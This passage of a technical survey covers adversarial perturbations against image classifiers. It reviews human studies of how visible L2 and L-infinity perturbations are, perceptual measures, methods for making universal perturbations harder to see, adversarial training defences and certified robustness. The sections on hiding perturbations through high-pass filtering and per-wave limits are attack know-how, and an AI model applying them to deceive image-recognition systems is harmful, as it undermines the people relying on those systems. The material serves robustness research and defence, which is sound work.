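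The L2 and L-infinity norms differ most when a perturbation is concentrated in a small area. Suppose a perturbation of a 224 × 224 colour picture has an L2 norm of 2,000. If it is spread evenly across the picture, each value changes by 5.2, which is also the L-infinity norm, and the perturbation looks like faint grain. If it fills only a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, half a percent of the picture, each of the 768 values there changes by 72. The L-infinity norm is then 14 times as large, and the perturbation looks like a blotch. Real L2 patterns are usually between these extremes, like the one with a bird-like shape in its corner.

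A patch can still be hard to see if an attacker chooses its position and content carefully. In *IAP* (2025), 28 people with a background in machine learning compared clean and patched images side by side. They picked out ordinary patches 94.5 percent of the time and patches designed for low visibility 4.2 percent of the time.

### Two tests of pixel norms

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a small norm guarantees that two images look alike. They asked 399 people recruited online to label 25 small images each, choosing from ten labels. Some participants saw the originals, some saw images altered to fool only a network, and some saw images altered to mislead people as well. The table gives the share of correct labels, with perturbation sizes on the 0–1 scale.

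| Limit on the change | Originals | Altered to fool a network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4–5% of pixels on average (digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

With the L2 norm fixed at 6, people labelled 89 percent of images correctly in one group and 57 percent in another. A perturbation can therefore stay within the norm limit and still visibly change an image. A perturbation with a large norm can also be hard to notice, since a slight rotation or shift can change individual pixel values by 0.87 and leave the picture looking much the same.

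These perturbations are much larger than the usual universal ones. An L2 norm of 6 on CIFAR-10, if spread evenly, changes each value by about 28 on the 0–255 scale, and the L-infinity limit is 25.5 on the same scale. The task also tested recognition, and people can see noise that is far too weak to make them misidentify an image.

The L2 limit allows every pattern that the L-infinity limit does, because a pattern of plus or minus 0.1 everywhere has an L2 norm of 5.5. The worst case under the L2 limit is therefore at least as misleading as the worst case under the L-infinity limit. L-infinity changes look more disruptive in the table probably because the L2 search stopped short of the worst case, although the two tests also used different participants and images.

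Sen and colleagues tested detection instead. Their participants started with a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen a change to it until they could just see the change. They could return to the original at any time. Of 68 people recruited, 42 passed the attention checks.

The table shows the perturbation size, on the 0–255 scale, at which the median participant noticed some of the changes. The L3 norm is the cube root of the sum of the cubed absolute changes. The L2 and L3 figures follow from the median change per value.

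| Picture | Change | L-infinity | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Red channel of 288 scattered pixels | 57.5 | 976 | 380 |
| Panda | All three channels of 96 scattered pixels | 31 | 526 | 205 |
| Panda | Block of 101 × 101 pixels | 6 | 1,050 | 188 |
| Panda | Whole picture, lower contrast | 9.5 | 4,920 | 613 |
| Panda | Whole picture, fast gradient sign pattern | about 4 | about 2,060 | about 257 |
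| Cat | Red channel of 288 scattered pixels | 62 | 1,052 | 409 |
| Cat | Red channel of 288 pixels around the eyes | 37 | 628 | 244 |
| Cat | Block of 8 × 12 pixels | 35 | 594 | 231 |
| Cat | Block of 101 × 101 pixels | 12 | 2,099 | 375 |

If a norm matched perception, its column would show the same number for every change to a given picture. None of the three columns does, and the top two rows rule out every other Lp norm as well. The changes in those rows each alter 288 values by equal amounts, so at equal strength they have the same Lp norm for every p. Yet the median participant noticed one at a strength of 31 and the other only at 57.5. The two red patterns on the cat differ only in position, and people noticed the one around the eyes at a much lower strength.

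The fast gradient sign pattern is the most relevant because it changes nearly every value by the same amount, as a strong L-infinity universal perturbation does. The median participant saw it on the panda image at about ±4. A similar pattern at the usual bound of 10 would presumably be obvious to anyone who can switch between the two versions of the image. Even a perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000, if spread evenly, would change each value by 5.2, which is slightly above the threshold.

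### Detection at the usual L-infinity sizes

Most people who see an altered photograph have no original to compare it with. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports a study in which 330 people looked at bird photographs one at a time and said whether each was altered. The perturbations were specific to each image. Participants usually missed changes of 1/255 and 2/255, noticed 4/255 more often than not, and noticed 8/255 over 80 percent of the time. Detection was probably easier than it would be in ordinary use, because each person saw five versions of each of ten pictures and the instructions included examples of the noise.

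Other studies of image-specific perturbations found higher thresholds:

- In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared original and altered face photographs side by side. At 4/255 they did no better than chance.
- In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people graded 31 pairs of images from 1 (no visible difference) to 3 (a visible and annoying one). The average grade was below 2 for sizes up to 8 and above 2.5 for 16 and 32. An average just below 2 could still mean that most people saw the change.
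- *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested an attack on models that process images and text. Told to look for altered images, people flagged 27.4 percent of them at a size of 8 and 42 percent at 16.

At a perturbation size of 8, the detection rate was over 80 percent in one study and 27.4 percent in another. The studies used different tasks and photographs, so the difference in rates cannot be attributed to the pattern's shape alone.

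A second experiment in the 2026 paper keeps the task the same. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a size limit of 16, and had to select the 20 that looked most altered. They selected 84 percent of the images from one attack, 54 percent from another and about 30 percent from each of the remaining two. So visibility varies a great deal within one L-infinity bound. These figures compare the attacks with each other but are not detection rates. All 40 images were altered, although the instructions said that only half were, and because people had to select 20, the average had to be 50 percent. The two attacks selected about 30 percent of the time were less conspicuous than the other two but may still have been visible.

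### How far the results apply to universal patterns

Few viewing tests include universal perturbations. A recent one comes from image protection, in which the owner of a photograph adds a perturbation to stop other people from manipulating it. In *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), 72 people saw each face for two seconds and rated its artefacts from 1 to 5. They rated three methods, including CMUA, a universal watermark. Such a test can rank protection methods, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the norm, because the methods differ in much more than perturbation size.

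Studies of image-specific perturbations are currently the best guide to how visible universal perturbations are, but the universal ones are probably more visible than these studies suggest.

An image-specific perturbation can be hidden in the texture of its own picture, but a universal one applies the same pattern to every picture, whether it shows gravel or sky. Someone who sees many altered pictures could therefore learn to recognise the pattern. Universal patterns also contain more recognisable shapes. Park and colleagues found that the strength of L2 patterns varies so widely from patch to patch that they rescaled the patches before comparing them. This variation affects visibility because a viewer needs to notice only the strongest patch.

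The minimal perturbation of an ImageNet picture typically has an L2 norm of about 52, so finding that people can't see it is almost no evidence about whether they can see a universal perturbation with a norm of 2,000. Results from studies that fix the L-infinity size apply much better to universal perturbations.

### What perceptual measures add to a norm

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two pictures in small windows. For each window, it multiplies three factors that compare average brightness, contrast and local structure. The final score is the average over all windows, and is 1 for identical pictures.

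Unlike a norm, SSIM takes the underlying picture into account. Suppose random noise with a standard deviation of 10 falls on a window without changing its average brightness. If σ² is the variance of the original window and the noise is unrelated to the picture, the contrast and structure factors together give

(2σ² + C) / (2σ² + 100 + C)

where C is a small constant, usually 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. On a perfectly flat window, σ is 0 and the score is 0.37. On a textured window with σ = 50, it is 0.98. The noise has the same norm in both cases, but SSIM gives a much worse score to the flat window, where people would notice it more.

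The CIFAR-10 experiments of Sharif and colleagues support this use of SSIM. They altered one set of images towards high SSIM and another towards low SSIM within the same norm limit, and people's accuracy on the two sets differed by 32 percentage points under L2 and 43 under L-infinity. But SSIM also has clear failures. A slightly transformed picture of a horse scored only 0.36 against the original. A portrait with someone else's face swapped in scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for the original portrait with added noise.

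A learned perceptual distance, such as LPIPS, runs both pictures through a trained network and compares the network's internal responses, weighted to agree with human judgments. In principle this can capture texture, colour and shape together. Sen and colleagues tested a simpler version that was not fitted to human judgments, using the distance between the two pictures in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. For just-noticeable changes to the macaw, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for an adversarial pattern. These distances match human perception poorly, since both changes were just noticeable, but the test put the measure at a disadvantage because the adversarial pattern was designed to disturb the same network. The result is weak evidence about LPIPS, but it points to a general risk that an attacker may be able to fool the network that measures visibility as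 well as the classifier.

Of all the measures that Sen and colleagues tried, including SSIM, the L3 norm came closest to the human data.

### Making universal patterns less visible

In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) removed the coarse part of the perturbation. Their method relies on a difference between how people and networks classify images. When the researchers combined the coarse content of one photograph with the fine detail of another, the result looked to them like the first photograph. The network VGG-19 gave these combined images the label of the second photograph in 20.4 percent of cases and the label of the first in 0.5 percent.

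The search passes the perturbation v through a high-pass filter before adding it to each image. The filter removes waves with fewer than 30 cycles across the image both horizontally and vertically. These waves are only about 7 percent of the components, but they include the broad blotches and colour shifts. All perturbations had an L-infinity bound of 10/255.

| Network | Fooling rate without filter | With high-pass filter | Cost in points |
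|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.4% | 91.1% | 3.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 86.0% | 84.4% | 1.6 |
| VGG-16 | 92.6% | 92.3% | 0.3 |
| VGG-19 | 94.4% | 90.1% | 4.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 86.7% | 78.4% | 8.3 |

This loss is modest on most of the networks. However, the researchers judged the filtered pattern to be much less visible from their own view of example images, and the size may not be exactly the same because their pseudocode clips the pattern before filtering it. Filtering cannot increase the L2 norm, but it can push single values back above 10/255. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the fine detail universal patterns need should make them easy to detect, presumably for a program that looks for it.

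The opposite approach, forcing the pattern to be smooth, lowered the fooling rate sharply in their tests.

Deng and Karam instead gave each of the 64 wave patterns its own limit, set at twice its just-noticeable difference. They adapted the original algorithm to these limits and compared the adapted version with the original at an L-infinity bound of 10. The columns show fooling rates for different selections of waves.

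| Network | Ordinary pattern | Middle waves only | Middle and fine waves | All waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 84.8% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| VGG-19 | 86.6% | 86.0% | 90.3% | 94.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0% | 83.1% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 55.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Deng and Karam judged from examples that the pattern with all waves was about as visible as the ordinary one, and that the pattern with only middle and fine waves was nearly imperceptible. Leaving out the coarse waves lowered the fooling rate by 1.9 to 4.2 points on five networks and by 11.4 on Inception-v3. Almost all of their "middle" waves are fine enough to pass the high-pass filter of Zhang and colleagues, so the two papers agree that the finer waves cause most of the fooling.

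But these patterns may also have a larger L2 norm. Compared with a pattern of plus or minus 10 everywhere, one with every wave at its limit would have 5.5 times the energy, and the middle waves alone would allow 1.9 times. The actual patterns had less energy than the 5.5 maximum because many of the finer waves stayed below their limits. Some of the gain in fooling rate may still come from a larger L2 norm. If so, norms are an even poorer measure of visibility, because the less visible pattern would have the larger norm.

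Deng and Karam applied similar limits to a generator in *Towards Imperceptible Universal Attacks on Texture Recognition* (2020). Compared with an ordinary generator bounded at 10, theirs had an average fooling rate 0.4 and 1.3 points lower on two texture datasets and 0.8 to 4.7 points higher on four others. They scored example images with a version of structural similarity designed for textures. Their method scored best in every example but one, where a rival method with plainly visible colour distortion scored higher.

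These limits vary with the width of the waves but are the same for every picture. The watermarking thesis uses a map that also varies across each picture, allowing larger changes where local contrast is high. An attacker could multiply a stored universal pattern by such a map, but would have to compute a new map for each picture. The change would differ from picture to picture, so it would no longer be a universal perturbation in the strict sense.

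A content-dependent map would make the pattern weakest on smooth pictures, but the loss in fooling rate might be small. Zhang and colleagues found that pictures with a lot of fine detail resist universal perturbations better than smooth ones, so the map would add strength where the attack needs it most. Edge masks are a cruder way to move changes away from the main object, but Şen designed them to reduce the norm, not to hide the pattern.

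### Which norm predicts visibility better

*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) argues for L2 over L-infinity because visibility depends on how many pixels change as well as on the largest change. The medians from Sen and colleagues give this some support. For the panda, the largest threshold in the table is 14 times the smallest under L-infinity, 9 times under L2 and 3 times under L3. For the cat, the ratios are 5, 3.5 and 1.8. The thresholds vary less under L2 than under L-infinity, so L2 predicts visibility somewhat better for these changes, and L3 predicts it better than both. The evidence is thin because it comes from nine medians on two photographs, and none of the changes is a universal perturbation.

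When a change is concentrated in a small area, the L2 norm understates its visibility and the L-infinity norm overstates it. The median participant noticed the small block on the cat at less than a third of the L2 norm needed for the large block, but at almost three times the L-infinity norm. For patterns that change every value by the same amount, the two norms are proportional, so neither predicts visibility better.

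A bound has to exclude the most conspicuous pattern an attacker might use, so a norm that predicts visibility well may not make the better bound. On a 224 × 224 picture, an L-infinity bound of 10 keeps the L3 norm at or below 532. An L2 bound of 2,000 allows an L3 norm of 274 if the change is spread evenly, 661 if it fills the 16 × 16 patch, and about 1,000 if it is concentrated in 61 extreme values. If the L3 norm is a fair guide to visibility, typical L2 patterns at these bounds may be less visible than L-infinity ones, but only the L-infinity bound rules out a glaring patch.

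## Tests and formal guarantees on defended models

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested a simple defence alongside their original attack. Their perturbation had fooled VGG-F on 93.7 percent of images at an L-infinity bound of 10. They trained the network further on photographs with universal perturbations added from a pool, then computed a new perturbation against the retrained network. The new perturbation still fooled it on 76.2 percent of images at the same bound, and further rounds of retraining did not lower the rate.

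The weak point of retraining defences is probably their fixed pool of perturbations. A network has many universal perturbations in nearly unrelated directions, and it can learn to ignore the ones in the pool while staying sensitive to the rest. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018), suspect that this kind of overfitting explains the modest results of the early retraining defences. Computing a fresh universal perturbation at every training step would avoid the overfitting, but each one needs a search over thousands of images.

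The 2017 defence by Akhtar, Liu and Mian leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second network in front of it to detect and correct perturbed images. Mummadi and colleagues object that this assumes the attacker doesn't know about the second network.

### Training the network and the perturbation together

*Universal Adversarial Training* keeps a single perturbation v throughout training and updates it alongside the network's weights. Each step uses one batch of images:

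1. Add v to the images and adjust the weights to lower the average loss.
2. Change every value of v by the full size bound ξ, in the direction that raises the average loss.
3. Cut v back to the L-infinity bound.

If v starts at zero, steps this large keep each of its values at −ξ, 0 or +ξ, close to the plus-or-minus patterns derived from the linear theory. The procedure takes twice as much computation as ordinary training. Another version gets both updates from one gradient calculation and adds almost no computation.

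The researchers then attacked each finished network with a new universal perturbation. The perturbation's size was limited to 8 for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 and 10 for AlexNet on ImageNet.

| Network | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate perturbation for each image | 87.3% | 86.1% |
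| CIFAR-10 | Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| AlexNet | Universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| AlexNet | Universal, low-cost | 48.4% | 28.3% |

Universal training lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 6.9 points on AlexNet. If the perturbation never turned a wrong answer into a right one, the fooling rate on the hardened CIFAR-10 network was between 1.7 and 8.2 percent. Under the same assumption, the range for the hardened AlexNet is wider, from 7.5 to 58 percent, because that network mislabels half the clean images. The paper also reports that universal training raised the accuracy of ResNet-101 under attack from 7.2 to 74.4 percent.

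These results depend on the strength of the attack. The hardened CIFAR-10 network was 93.3 percent accurate against the original algorithm, so a tester using only that algorithm would have thought the network almost immune.

The protection is also specific to perturbations shared across images. An attack that computed a separate perturbation for each image cut the hardened network's accuracy to 17.2 percent. A version that updated v with the Adam optimiser was slightly more accurate on clean images (94.3 percent) and about as accurate under universal attack (91.6 percent), but only 2.6 percent accurate under per-image attacks.

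### Sharing a perturbation within a group

Mummadi and colleagues doubt that a single perturbation v, updated slightly at each step, can keep up with the network's changing weights. Their method splits each batch into groups of s images, computes a new perturbation for each group in a few gradient steps, and trains on a weighted mix of clean and perturbed images. With s = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training, which uses a separate perturbation for each image.

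An attacker who can choose one vector per group of images can choose the same vector for every group, so the worst loss under group perturbations is at least as high as under a universal perturbation. For the same reason, it is no higher than when each image has its own perturbation. Larger groups bring the training problem closer to the universal one with essentially no extra computation, since training requires a gradient for every image anyway.

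As in the reversed search, the researchers measured robustness by looking for the smallest L-infinity norm at which a universal perturbation made 75 percent of predictions wrong. They write δ for this target error rate, not for the share of surviving images. They ran a binary search with ten rounds over sizes between 0 and 255, running a new attack at each size they tried. As in any such search, the result is only an upper bound on the size an attacker needs.

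The paper's supplement lists every trained network. The table shows a selection, with groups of 64 on CIFAR-10 and groups of 32 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Data | Training | Accuracy on clean images | Size for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, mild | 93.4% | 22.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Shared, strong | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate | 89.7% | 38.1 |
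| ImageNet subset | Ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet subset | Shared, mild | 77.4% | 14.9 |
| ImageNet subset | Shared, strong | 72.7% | 25.6 |
| ImageNet subset | Separate | 71.8% | 23.9 |

Mild training raised the perturbation size needed to fool the model by 50 to 80 percent with almost no loss of clean accuracy, while training strong enough to triple it lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

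The advantage of shared over separate perturbations is less certain. On the ImageNet subset, two networks with about 75 percent clean accuracy, one trained each way, both required a perturbation of size about 20. The measurements are noisy. Three CIFAR-10 networks were trained identically except for the size of their separate perturbations, which was 18, 22 or 26, and the perturbation sizes measured for them afterward were 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8. The search may well have missed a smaller perturbation for the second network, although training can vary too. A difference of 2 to 6 units is therefore weak evidence, but noise is a poor explanation for a tripling.

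Mummadi and colleagues also reran the 2017 retraining defence on CIFAR-10, with ten new patterns in each of five rounds. Adversarial training, with or without sharing, gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness. It was also faster, at 189 seconds per epoch compared with 3,118.

Viewers in the studies of image-specific noise often noticed L-infinity changes of 4 to 8, so the patterns of size 25 or 44 in the table should be plain to see. Some of the strongest patterns hid the object so completely that a person could not have labelled the picture either. A wrong label on such a picture is little evidence of a flaw in the network.

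In a test on street scenes, the attacker needed a universal perturbation of size 19.9 to impose a false label map on 95 percent of the pixels against the ordinary network, 62.5 after separate training and 111.7 after shared training. When the attacker could make a different perturbation for each scene, separate training was the stronger defence, with a required size of 11 compared with 5.9 after shared training. Mummadi and colleagues suggest that a perturbation made for one scene can erase its edges, while a universal one can only add new structure, so shared training teaches the network to resist little except added structure.

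Defended networks also spread their errors over many classes, whereas undefended ones assign nearly all perturbed images to the same class. Jetley and colleagues based part of their account of features on that concentration, and the supplement recommends re-examining it on defended models.

### What a certificate proves

An attack gives only a lower bound on F(ξ), the highest fooling rate possible with a perturbation of size at most ξ. A certificate gives an upper bound, because it is a proof that covers every perturbation within that size limit.

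Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, define the worst case as the smallest γ such that no vector within the bound has a fooling rate above γ. This γ is the same quantity as F(ξ). In practice, they certify a lower limit on accuracy, the share of images that keep the *correct* label under the worst vector. Subtracting that limit from 100 percent gives an upper limit on the error rate.

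Researchers already had methods for proving that no perturbation within a bound can fool a particular image. Counting the images that pass gives a valid certificate against universal perturbations, but it is too strict. The earlier classifier gives one label to positive numbers and another to negative ones. With two images at +1 and −1 and ξ = 1.5, a change of −1.5 fools the first image and a change of +1.5 fools the second, so neither passes and the certified accuracy is zero. But a single v would have to be at most −1 to fool the first image and at least +1 to fool the second, which is impossible, so at least half the answers stay correct.

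The proof averages the correct label's margins, which are 1 + v on the first image and 1 − v on the second. The average is 1 for any v, so at least one margin is always positive.

Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, apply the same reasoning to real networks. For each image i, they compute a linear function aᵢ + Lᵢ·v that never exceeds the true margin for any v within the bound. They then look for non-negative weights λᵢ, adding up to 1, that maximise

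Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ − ξ · ‖Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ‖₁

If the result is positive, no vector within the L-infinity bound fools every image in the group. In the example, a₁ and a₂ are both 1, L₁ is +1 and L₂ is −1. With equal weights, the second term is zero and the result is 1. Putting all the weight on one image is the same as attempting a proof for that image alone, and gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is inconclusive.

A joint proof improves on separate proofs because of cancellation between the Lᵢ. If all the images were vulnerable in exactly the same direction, nothing would cancel and the joint proof would be no better than separate ones. Shared directions also make universal perturbations strong, so joint proofs help least on the networks most vulnerable to these perturbations.

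### From a batch of images to all images

*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presented the first certificate of robustness to universal perturbations. The method computes a linear lower bound on the margin between the correct class and each rival class for every image in a batch. An optimisation program then finds the single perturbation v that leaves the fewest images provably correct. The number of binary variables depends on the number of images and classes but not on the size of the network, which keeps the problem manageable.

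Their second contribution extends the result to images outside the batch. With probability at least 1 − q, the network's accuracy over the whole population under any allowed v is at least the certified accuracy on a random batch of n images, minus a correction t that solves

(1 + 4t) · ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) · ln(1/q)

The worst v for the whole population doesn't depend on the batch, so its score on a random batch is close to its true score. The certified minimum for the batch is no higher than that batch score. At 95 percent confidence, the correction is about 32 percentage points for 20 images, 13 for 100 and 4 for 1,000.

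Banerjee and Singh tightened the linear bounds by tuning them jointly for several images. They compared three kinds of certificate on batches of 20 handwritten digits from MNIST or 10 pictures from CIFAR-10, and averaged the results over ten batches. The table converts the L-infinity bounds to the 0–255 scale. Interval training makes a network easier to verify by training it on worst-case ranges for its outputs.

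| Data and training | Bound | Separate proofs | Zeng and colleagues | Banerjee and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 20.4 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, interval | 51 | 80.5% | 82.0% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, interval | 3 | 46.0% | 50.0% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10, interval (smaller network) | 6 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |

The joint proofs of Banerjee and Singh certify up to 25 points more than separate proofs in these rows. The method is still incomplete, meaning it can fail to prove something true, because its linear functions only approximate the network from below.

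Branch and bound reduces this looseness. It picks a ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative, treats the two cases as separate problems in which the unit is exactly linear, and repeats until it has proved every case or found a real counterexample. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name RABBit as an early use of this approach against universal perturbations, but describe proofs about several inputs at once as still much underexplored. Their own system splits on the difference between a unit's values for two inputs. They test it on global robustness, which requires any two inputs within an L-infinity distance to give similar outputs. This property allows a different change for each input, so, like separate proofs, it is stricter than a guarantee against universal perturbations needs to be.

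### Training for certificates

Xu and Singh based their training method, CITRUS, on the fact that a universal perturbation has to fool more than one image. They compute an ordinary adversarial perturbation for each image in a batch. On each image, they then train the network to resist small boxes of perturbations around those computed for the other images. They leave out the image's own perturbation because it matters only if it also fools another image.

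CITRUS was compared with three training methods designed for single-image certificates, and the table lists whichever of the three had the highest certified accuracy. TinyImageNet contains 64 × 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes.

| Data | L-infinity bound | CITRUS, clean | CITRUS, certified | Best single-image method, clean | Best single-image method, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 99.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
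| MNIST | 76.5 | 99.0% | 95.6% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 67.0% | 79.8% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 63.1% | 39.9% | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 35.6% | 26.3% | 29.0% | 24.7% |

CITRUS mainly improves clean accuracy and hardly changes certified accuracy. When Xu and Singh put each image's own perturbation back into training on CIFAR-10 at size 8, clean accuracy fell from 63.1 to 50.2 percent and certified accuracy rose by 0.2 points. Training at that size took almost 20 hours on one graphics card, about four times as long as one of the single-image methods.

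### The gap between attack and certificate

Xu and Singh also certified networks hardened by adversarial training. Their clean accuracies match two in *Universal Adversarial Training*, so the two papers probably describe the same networks, one from the attacker's side and one from the prover's. For CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity bound of 8, the combined results are:

| Training | Error rate on clean images | Error rate reached by an attack | Highest error rate not ruled out |
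|---|---|---|---|
| Separate perturbation for each image | 12.8% | 13.9% | 100% |
| Universal (Adam version) | 5.7% | 8.4% | 99.1% |
| CITRUS | 36.9% | not reported | 60.1% |

For the universally trained network, the true worst case is between 8.4 and 99.1 percent. For the CITRUS network, the range is much narrower, between 36.9 and 60.1 percent, but its lower end is higher than any attack achieved on the other two networks. Universal training is the better choice for someone who trusts the attacks, but anyone who needs a proof would have to accept a network that misclassifies more than a third of clean images.

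Part of the 99.1 percent comes from how Xu and Singh measure accuracy: they find the worst v for five images at a time and average the results. They prove that this average never overstates the accuracy on the whole dataset, but an attacker who gets a new vector for every five images is much stronger than one who must use a single vector for the whole dataset. The universally trained network is very weak against perturbations made for single images, so vectors made for five images might fool the network on most of them. Even a perfect verifier could then report a low accuracy. Larger sets would help, but Banerjee and Singh's experiments stop at 50 images.

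Proving robustness separately for each image could not close the gap either. If the 2.6 percent accuracy under per-image attacks was also measured at size 8, no image-by-image verifier could certify more than 2.6 percent of images on that network.

### Guarantees for L2 and for large images

Nearly all the certificates so far are for L-infinity. Banerjee and Singh show that their method works for any Lp norm, with the last term of their formula becoming ξ · ‖Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ‖₂ under L2, but their experiments use only L-infinity. Xu and Singh mention other norms as a possible extension. An L-infinity certificate also covers every vector whose L2 norm is at most the same number, but this is a small range. At size 8 on CIFAR-10, it covers L2 norms up to 8, while the usual ImageNet L2 bound, scaled to allow the same change per value on CIFAR-10, would be about 290.

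Randomised smoothing gives L2 guarantees. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer, which makes each prediction slower and the guarantee probabilistic. *UniCR* (2022) extends smoothing to any Lp norm and any continuous noise distribution. "Universal" in its title refers to this range of norms, and each of its certificates covers a single image.

The inequality that limited the channel decoders also holds for a classifier that sees each picture once through Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. It shows that smoothing can only guarantee robustness to perturbations much smaller than those the attacks use. Suppose the error rate with noise is 30 percent and has to stay below 50 percent. With σ = 64, a quarter of the full pixel range, the guarantee covers L2 norms up to about 34. Covering the usual bound of 2,000 would require a σ of about 3,800, which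 would destroy the picture because pixel values only go up to 255.

Under L-infinity, the gap between attack bounds and certified bounds is smaller but still large. Attacks on ImageNet classifiers and image–text models use bounds of 10 to 12, usually on images of 224 × 224 pixels. The largest photographs in these certification experiments are the 64 × 64 images of TinyImageNet, where the certified accuracy was 26.3 percent at a bound of 1. Banerjee and Singh say that deterministic verifiers, including theirs, do not scale to networks trained on ImageNet. The photographs in Fukuda and colleagues' 2026 tests are also small, and come from CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset. For the ImageNet networks in the 2017 table, attacks have therefore shown what fooling rates are possible at L-infinity 10 and L2 2,000, but none of these certificates provides a useful upper limit.
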